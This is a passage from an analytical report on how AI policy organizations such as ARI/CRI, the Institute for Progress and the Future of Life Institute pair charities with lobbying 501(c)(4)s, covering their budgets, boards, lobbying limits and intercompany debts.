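In 2024 the division was less clear than the website suggests. CRI had no employees and spent $954,332, of which $935,000 was a single grant to the Aspen Institute, another charity. CRI reported that it had reviewed the proposal to make sure the money would go only to charitable purposes, and had attended the events the grant paid for. It reported no lobbying.

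ARI spent $542,431 on policy research and analysis. Using nondeductible money for this kept charity funds well away from lobbying but gave up the tax advantage of having a charity. If CRI had paid for the same work with fully deductible gifts from donors in the 24 percent bracket, those donors would have saved about $130,000 in taxes. Some of the work may not have been suitable for CRI, however, because ARI said the work was partly meant to advance ARI's own policy agenda.

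### Budgets and funders

The figures below come from Siviq, which reproduces the data in both organizations' 2024 returns.

| 2024 | ARI | CRI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,244,469 | $4,631,047 |
| Expenses | $2,592,128 | $954,332 |
| Employees | 8 | 0 |
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll tax | $1,353,285 | $0 |
| Outside lobbyists | $467,500 | $0 |
| Grants to other organizations | $3,198 | $935,000 |
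| Cash and savings at year end | $265,428 | $2,566,432 |
| Promised gifts not yet received | $3,100,000 | $1,500,000 |

ARI's lobbying would have exceeded the limit for a charity. If the two organizations had been a single charity with the 501(h) election, and all of their combined $3.55 million in spending had counted in calculating the limit, it would have been about $327,000. ARI paid two outside lobbying firms $467,500, and its own staff also lobbied. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported to Congress lobbying expenses of $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024 and named two senior employees as lobbyists.

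Both organizations raised far more than they spent, but much of the money had not yet arrived. ARI ended the year with $3.1 million in pledges and enough cash for about five weeks at its 2024 rate of spending.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $3 million grant over two years for CRI's general support. The $1.5 million that CRI was still owed at the end of 2024 may be the second half of that grant. Founders Pledge's *Center for Responsible Innovation* also recommends CRI to donors.

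The evidence about who funds ARI is weaker. According to an AI-written summary on Impala, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave ARI $16.8 million. That is almost three times ARI's total revenue for 2023 and 2024, so the figure must include later years or be wrong. If the summary is right about the funder, related donors support both organizations in the pair, and each organization receives the kind of money it can use.

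CRI will eventually need more donors. A charity of its type generally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, although the IRS can accept as little as a tenth if other facts are favorable. Only part of a large gift from one donor counts as public support. CRI's public support was 26 percent in 2024, but the test doesn't apply during a charity's first five years. A charity that fails the test becomes a private foundation and can no longer lobby.

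### Boards and staff

Each organization had three voting directors at the end of 2024. Carson was president of both and appears to have been the only person on both boards.

| Person | At ARI | At CRI |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | President, 10 hours a week, unpaid | President and treasurer, 5 hours, unpaid |
| Eric Gastfriend | Executive director, 40 hours, $260,860 | Executive director, 1 hour, unpaid |
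| Adam Pastrich | Chief of staff from June, 40 hours, $102,711 | Chief of staff, 1 hour, unpaid |
| Thomas Adelson | Director and treasurer from December, 1 hour, unpaid | None |
| Jennifer Bennett and Terence Hagans | None | Directors, 1 hour each, unpaid |

ARI reported that two of its three directors were independent. Carson and Adelson were unpaid, so the third director must have been one of ARI's paid employees, most likely Gastfriend. CRI's three directors were Carson, Bennett and Hagans.

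Two of the charity's three directors have no seat on the (c)(4)'s board, which is close to the design that Schadler and Ratliff recommend for pairs that may take part in elections. Both organizations answered "no" when asked whether they had a related organization, because one shared director out of three is not a majority.

ARI paid Gastfriend and Pastrich, and they spent about an hour a week on CRI. If ARI paid them for that time, it gave CRI labor worth roughly $8,900, which a (c)(4) is allowed to do. CRI's accounts include no donated services, possibly because the two men volunteered or because the accountants thought the amount too small to record.

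The arrangement has probably changed since then. By August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team* page listed 36 people, many of them policy researchers and analysts, but did not indicate whether any of them worked for CRI.

ARI also has a political committee, ARI PAC (2026), which told the Federal Election Commission that it had met the conditions for giving a candidate up to $5,000 per election. The committee's name includes ARI's full name, as the rules require, but does not mention CRI.

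CRI is more exposed on the web because its 2024 return lists ari.us, the (c)(4)'s website, as its own, and its description appears there. If ARI endorses candidates on that site, CRI would be safer with a separate one.

### The $110,283 that ARI owed CRI

ARI reported that it owed CRI $110,283 at the end of 2024, and CRI's return lists an asset of the same amount. Neither group reported a related organization, so neither had to file the schedule that would show what kind of transaction produced the debt.

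It can't be a bill for CRI's staff, since CRI had none. Nor is it likely to be for office costs, because CRI spent only $19,332 on everything apart from the Aspen grant. Other explanations are possible:

- A donor sent ARI money that was meant for CRI, and ARI had not yet passed it on.
- CRI paid some of ARI's bills and expected repayment.
- CRI lent ARI cash.

The first would be routine bookkeeping. In the other two cases, a charity would have temporarily financed a lobbying organization. That would not necessarily be a subsidy if ARI repaid the money promptly, with interest if it was a loan. The sum was about 4 percent of ARI's spending that year.

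Carson was president of ARI, which owed the money, and treasurer of CRI, which was owed it. CRI's conflict-of-interest policy requires a director to leave the room when the board discusses a matter in which he has a financial interest. Carson earned nothing from either organization in 2024, so the policy may not have applied to him. It would still have been sensible to let CRI's other two directors decide how to handle the debt without him. The 2025 returns should show whether ARI has paid.

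### Brad Carson's other organization

Carson is also an example of one person leading several separate organizations. He left the presidency of the University of Tulsa in May 2025 to run ARI and CRI full time. Roll Call reported that in the same year he and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded Public First Action, a (c)(4) that supports candidates through super PACs. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) reports that he was still speaking for the Public First network after the November 2026 elections. Tax law allows him to hold these roles as long as he keeps his campaign work separate from his role at CRI. The 2024 returns predate Public First Action, so they can't show how he divides his time among the three organizations or whether Public First Action shares staff with ARI and CRI.

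### The Institute for Progress and IFP Action

The Institute for Progress (IFP) and its (c)(4), IFP Action, disclose more about their shared costs than ARI and CRI do. The charity came first in this pair, with IFP forming in 2021 and IFP Action in 2022.

IFP mainly wants to speed up progress, whereas an AI safety group such as the Center for AI Safety exists to prevent harm from AI. IFP describes itself as a think tank that works to "accelerate and shape the direction" of scientific, technological and industrial progress (*Institute for Progress*, Charity Navigator). AI is one of several subjects it covers, and its best-paid employees in 2024 included two immigration specialists, an infrastructure fellow and a director of emerging technology policy. Its mission also includes safeguarding humanity's future, and it may support some of the same bills as AI safety groups.

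IFP, the charity, does nearly all of the work. In 2024 it had 16 employees and spent $3,597,698, while IFP Action had no employees and spent $180,929. IFP Action's largest expense was $107,500 for government relations. IFP also reported some lobbying of its own. If IFP had made the 501(h) election and all its spending counted in the calculation, its lobbying limit would have been about $330,000, so IFP Action's whole budget could have fit under it. The (c)(4) may be more useful to IFP as a reserve for a busier year. IFP Action had $1.2 million in net assets, mostly from 2023, when it raised $1,541,660, according to Cause IQ's *Ifp Action*.

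The same five people sat on the boards of IFP and IFP Action: co-chief executives Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, and three outside directors. This makes the two organizations related under the form's rules, and IFP Action named IFP on Schedule R. On its return, IFP counted three of the five as independent, excluding Stapp and Watney because it pays them, while IFP Action counted all five. Pay from a related organization also rules out independence, so IFP Action should have counted three as well.

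Although identical boards leave nobody independent of both organizations, the three outside directors can at least approve cost-sharing terms without the two executives.

On Schedule R, IFP Action reported that it shared paid employees and facilities with IFP, but answered "no" when asked whether it had reimbursed IFP. That combination can be a sign of free labor, but other figures in the two returns, both on Siviq, suggest that IFP Action was running up a bill instead:

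| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| IFP Action's "other professional fees" for 2024 | $46,130 |
| IFP's income from services in 2024 | $46,130 |
| IFP Action's correction to earlier years' accounts | $46,245 |
| IFP Action's debt to IFP at the end of 2024 | $92,376 |

The 2024 fee and the correction add up to the debt, to within a dollar. Most likely, IFP charged IFP Action $46,130 for 2024 and $46,245 for earlier work, and IFP Action had paid neither by the end of the year. That would also make the "no" on reimbursement accurate, since IFP Action would not yet have paid anything.

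If so, the pair recorded its shared costs but settled them slowly. Part of the debt was apparently a year old or more, well past the 30 to 60 days that Alliance for Justice suggests. IFP Action could easily have paid, because it held $1,259,035 in money market funds.

The size of the bill is harder to judge, and settling it would require Stapp and Watney's timesheets. Each reported working 40 hours a week for IFP and 5 for IFP Action. IFP paid them $537,727 in total, including benefits, and IFP Action's share by hours, one ninth, would be $59,747. The $46,130 charge is lower than that, even before adding payroll tax or rent. But hours on a return are rough estimates, and some of the five may have been unpaid service on the board. If each man actually spent three hours a week on IFP Action, their time would account for about $37,500 of the charge, leaving about $8,600 for overhead.

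### The Alliance for Secure AI

The Alliance for Secure AI also uses two names. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, signed a *Lobbying Report* in January 2026 as chief executive of "The Alliance for Secure AI Action". The report covers the last quarter of 2025 and names him and two colleagues, Riki Parikh and Caleb Knapp, as lobbyists. They lobbied on the annual defense bill and six other bills, including the GUARD Act and the Chip Security Act.

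The second name and the amount of lobbying suggest a (c)(4) paired with a charity. The lobbying report confirms neither the (c)(4) status nor the charity, because such reports don't have to give an organization's tax status and this one lists no affiliate. The missing affiliate is only weak evidence against a pair, since filers have to list only organizations that help pay for and direct the lobbying. Readers can search for both names in the IRS's database of exempt organizations.

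Either a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4) could do some of the group's work. In August 2026, Steinhauser and Carson led a letter asking President Trump to investigate a security incident involving an OpenAI agent, according to a *Washington Post* story listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Requesting an investigation under existing law isn't lobbying, so a charity could sign such a letter without using any of its lobbying allowance.

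### Encode

Encode, whose legal name is Encode AI Corporation, began as a youth movement called Encode Justice. It co-sponsored California's SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes lobbying filings, describes Encode as a 501(c)(4) that has hired the lobbying firm HillNorth.

That form suits Encode's work. The group says it formally sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and helped pass similar laws in New York and Illinois. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, worked for the Action Fund in 2024. A charity could have done other parts of Encode's work, such as filing a court brief over OpenAI's restructuring, because trying to influence a court doesn't count as lobbying.

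Encode's website lists ten staff and does not mention an affiliated charity. Encode may still have one, because its listed funders include the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation, and foundations rarely give directly to a (c)(4). They may have supported a sister charity or a fiscal sponsor, given Encode restricted grants for educational projects, or funded Encode Justice before it took its present form. Until a record of a second organization is found, Encode is best classed as a single (c)(4).

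Another of Encode's funders, the Future of Life Institute, is a charity, so an unrestricted grant from it to Encode's (c)(4) could count as the institute's own lobbying.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity formed in 2014, works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports revenue of $549.5 million and spending of $16.1 million in 2021.

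FLI lobbies under its own name. It has hired the law firm Dentons, and its lobbying filings total about $450,000 through March 2026 (Congress.wiki). If it spent $16.1 million a year on its exempt purposes and had made the 501(h) election, it could legally spend up to about $953,000 a year on lobbying. The filings cover only federal lobbying, so their total excludes any work on state bills.

FLI may have a (c)(4) too. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* lists a subsidiary, Future of Life Action and Research (FLARE), as FLI's 501(c)(4) advocacy arm. The site's automated check rated this claim "unverifiable" because the FLI page it cites doesn't mention FLARE. FLARE could still exist without appearing on that page. FLI's tax returns would be a better test, since FLI has to list any organization it controls on Schedule R.

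Longterm Wiki also describes the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organizations, as a separate charity and a sister of FLI. Two charities aren't a pair in this report's sense, but if one controls the other, they may have to share a lobbying ceiling. That could constrain their lobbying, given FLI's size, because the ceiling for a whole group cannot exceed $1 million.

### The American Security Foundation and Fund

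A lesser-known pair consists of the American Security Foundation, a charity for research, scholarship and public awareness, and the American Security Fund, a (c)(4) that works with elected officials. The Foundation's *Organization Overviews* seeks $6.45 million over three years for the charity's priorities and marks which organization would receive the money for each project, so donors can tell before giving where their money will go. For example, the charity would receive $2.25 million for an AI safety communications hub.

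The document also asks for $1.5 million for the charity's general operations, including staff and legal costs. It doesn't say whether the Fund uses any of those staff.

The Fund emphasizes national security and American technological leadership when describing itself. In a lobbying filing, the consulting firm Allegiance Strategies describes the Fund, its client, as a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and biosecurity.

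### The groups compared

In this table, "unconfirmed" means a source suggests an organization exists or has a certain tax status, but no tax record or statement by the group establishes it.

| Group | Charity | (c)(4) | Leaders in common | Shared costs disclosed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI and CRI | CRI, 2024 | ARI, 2023 | Carson, Gastfriend and Pastrich | A formal agreement exists; ARI owed CRI $110,283 at the end of 2024 | The terms of the agreement, the reason for the debt, and who pays for CRI's research now |
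| Institute for Progress | IFP, 2021 | IFP Action, 2022 | All five directors | Shared staff and offices; IFP Action owed IFP $92,376 at the end of 2024 | Whether the charge covers the full cost, and when IFP Action paid |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Unconfirmed | Alliance for Secure AI Action, unconfirmed | Steinhauser | None | The tax status of both, their boards and their budgets |
| Encode | None identified | Encode AI Corporation | Not applicable | Not applicable | Whether foundations paid the (c)(4), a sponsor or a sister charity |
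| Future of Life Institute | FLI, 2014 | FLARE, unconfirmed | Unknown | None | Whether FLARE is active, who runs it and who funds it |
| American Security | American Security Foundation | American Security Fund | Unknown | None | Whether the two share staff, and how they divide the cost |
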